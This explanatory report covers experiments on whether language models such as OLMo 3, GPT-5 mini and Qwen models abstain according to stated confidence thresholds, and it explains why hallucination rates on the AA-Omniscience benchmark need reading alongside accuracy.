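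The prompt used the rule from Kalai and colleagues, under which the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below a threshold. Abstentions earned partial credit equal to that threshold. In one format, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates on 500 trivia questions.

| Format | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
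|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though the higher threshold required more caution.

The flat response is only partly explained by abstention having little room to rise above 93%. With the "I abstain" line, four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions, yet their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. The 12 checkpoints abstained on 55% of questions when they were allowed to say "I don't know" and given no threshold. Rewordings of the 75% rule without the "I abstain" line produced 10% to 35% abstention.

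Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that compares a fixed estimate of its chance of being right with the stated threshold should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 model did so on 40.1%. The reversals rule out a fixed estimate, but the threshold might itself have changed a model's estimate.

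Without the line, many of the abstentions were implicit. A grading model counted replies that never committed to an answer as abstentions, and its labels matched checked labels on 97% of a random sample. A simpler grader that searched for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions in three of the four families.

Permission to abstain has a similarly strong effect on some other models. In *I-CALM*, telling models that they could say "I don't know" reduced coverage on PopQA to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. A fuller prompt also asked models to state their confidence, listed principles such as truthfulness and humility, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions, calculated from its coverage and error rates. In the last row, a program withheld the answers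 with the lowest stated confidence until coverage matched the fuller prompt's.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 2.0 |
| Fuller prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 | 3.6 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 4.7 |

Abstaining at random would avoid only about 1.1 errors for each right answer lost, so all three methods were selective. Permission alone avoided the most errors but was the least selective. GPT-5 mini was also the only one of the three models tested that did better with a threshold on stated confidence than with the fuller prompt. On average, the gap between the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers withheld was 28.7% larger with the fuller prompt than with the threshold.

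Even so, GPT-5 mini did not follow the announced payoffs closely. They make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, but the model was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered. It scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining.

### Whether abstentions follow the model's own uncertainty

A model could ignore the stated threshold and still abstain on the answers it is least sure of. Moon found only weak and unstable signs of this. Without the "I abstain" line, checkpoints were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Most checkpoints nearly always stated confidence of 90% or more, so their stated confidence varied too little to be much help in deciding when to abstain.

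Results for P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, varied more. For each checkpoint, Moon compared the questions the model declined with an equal number of questions where P(True) was lowest. On average, the model's own choices withheld 6.8 more right answers per 100 abstentions than choosing by lowest P(True) would have. But checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the average shrank to 1.3 when Moon used only questions where the model gave the same answer under two prompts. The models probably didn't use all the information in P(True) when deciding whether to abstain, but these results are too unstable to show how much they missed.

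In a clearer test, the model doesn't have to estimate anything. Moon showed each checkpoint a question, its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 80%, for example, it should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between those two thresholds when the right decision changed, then subtracted the fall when the right decision stayed the same. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the released OLMo 3 model scored 0.093. When the rule required a 90% chance of being right, the OLMo 3 model was already as likely to answer as to abstain at a 68% chance.

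Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own P(True) as to the stated probability, so their low scores could partly reflect a difference between the two. When Moon posed the same choices without a real question, the average score rose to 0.182. Among larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with real questions, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on their own answers by only about 3 points. They could compare two numbers in a prompt but did not apply the rule when they had to supply one of the numbers themselves.

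During preference training, a model's token probabilities can become less calibrated while its decisions about when to answer get better. This stage increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average. AUROC barely changed, so the probabilities became more extreme but still ranked answers almost as well. Over the same stage, scores under the 75% rule improved in all four families.

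### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have a program, rather than the model, decide which answers to withhold. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into an estimated chance of being right. The program withheld each answer whose estimate did not exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage under this method, because the program applies every threshold to the same estimates.

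The table compares it with the "I abstain" line. The last column shows how far the average score exceeded the score for always abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, and an abstention earns credit equal to the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage: line → program | Accuracy on questions answered: line → program | Gain over always abstaining: line → program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% → 46% | 82% → 71% | 0.025 → 0.092 |
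| 75% | 9% → 17% | 84% → 82% | 0.008 → 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% → 4% | 81% → 89% | −0.005 → 0.001 |

The program's clear advantage at 50% came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those with the highest P(True) were not clearly more accurate than those the models chose to give. The "I abstain" line had made the models withhold many answers that were worth giving at a 50% threshold. At the higher thresholds, the differences were so small that regrading two or three replies per checkpoint would erase them.

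The program also depends on calibration data that resemble the questions users ask. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, it answered 29% of them at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the program too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. The amount of data matters too. For the released OLMo 3 model at a threshold of 75%, the program did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labeled questions and slightly better when calibrated on 200.

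### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 model on 2,276 trivia questions to decide for itself whether to answer. The stated thresholds were 50% and 90%. The training target was the model's own answer if that answer's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. If the model had learned this rule, it should have applied it to thresholds it had not seen in training.

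The model's coverage did not fall consistently as the threshold rose. It was 17% at a threshold of 30%, which was not used in training, but 31% at the stricter 50%, which was. Coverage then fell to 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and zero at 90%. Only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as the target at 90%, so the model may have learned little more than to abstain when the prompt contained a high number. The behavior was also easy to undo, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at 75% from 1% to more than 90%.

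Training with four thresholds instead of two worked better. As the threshold rose, the model answered fewer questions: 64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The share of questions with inconsistent decisions dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model scored higher than always abstaining would at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, but not at 75%. Asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of the questions. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so either the extra thresholds or the extra training could explain the improvement.

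The two-threshold OLMo 3 model seems to have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it would get wrong. Its choices were no better than those of a copy trained on another model's successes and failures. Qwen2.5-7B, however, made better choices when trained on its own record than when trained on another model's. Its score at the 75% threshold, which was not used in training, rose from −0.054 to 0.088 (always abstaining scores zero). This result came from one run on 500 questions, but it suggests that this kind of training can draw on information a model has about its own errors.

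Moon also trained models to state their confidence, using the estimated chance of being right as the target. Two of the three OLMo 3 runs stated "29%" after about 99% of their answers. Their Brier scores improved because the original model had stated near-certainty for almost every answer, much like Change A in the worked example. Qwen2.5-7B again did better. It used 14 different confidence values, and answering only when its stated confidence met a 75% threshold scored higher than always abstaining.

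### Reading a hallucination rate

Developers and users often compare released models on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score, called the index, is scaled from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a refusal scores zero, so the break-even threshold is 50%.

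The benchmark's hallucination rate answers a narrower question, namely how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model can lower its rate by abstaining at random. The table shows this for the worked example of 100 questions.

| Model | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
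|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 60 | 40 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines half at random (Change B) | 50% | 30 | 20 | 29% | 10 |
| Declines 90% at random | 10% | 6 | 4 | 4% | 2 |
| Declines the 40 doubtful answers in Change C | 60% | 54 | 6 | 13% | 48 |

The model that declines 90% of its questions at random has the lowest hallucination rate, although it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The index ranks it last. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, exposes the same problem, and together the two figures also determine coverage:

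Coverage = accuracy + hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In late 2025, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it got about 40% of all questions wrong and declined fewer than 6%. Its hallucination rate was high because it attempted nearly every question, but it still had the best index at the time because it answered so many correctly.

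Different models often lead on accuracy and hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Anthropic's models did well because of low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's because of high accuracy. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably gets this result mainly by declining most questions.

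Interpreting a low rate therefore requires knowing the accuracy. At 50% accuracy, a rate of 4% would mean 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is excellent discrimination. At 10% accuracy, the same rate would mean 10 right answers, about 4 wrong ones and 86 refusals.

Successive versions of one model are more informative to compare if their accuracy stays the same. Artificial Analysis reports 56% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Any large difference between their hallucination rates would therefore come from how often they decline to answer instead of answering incorrectly. A lower rate in the newer version would mean fewer errors with almost as many correct answers.

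Such a comparison still could not show what caused the change. A developer might lower the hallucination rate by penalizing wrong answers in training, fine-tuning on examples of abstention or changing the default instructions, and the score would not distinguish between these methods. The rate depends heavily on the prompt, even without further training. From Kalai and colleagues' figures, GPT-5-mini's rate was 25% with the question alone and 98% when the prompt told it never to abstain.

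System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, can help explain a model's behavior when they describe its training as well as its tests. Kalai and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Anthropic therefore penalizes wrong answers in testing, but this is not evidence that the training reward included the same penalty. If a developer has not disclosed how it trained a model to handle uncertainty, outsiders cannot work out the method from the model's scores.
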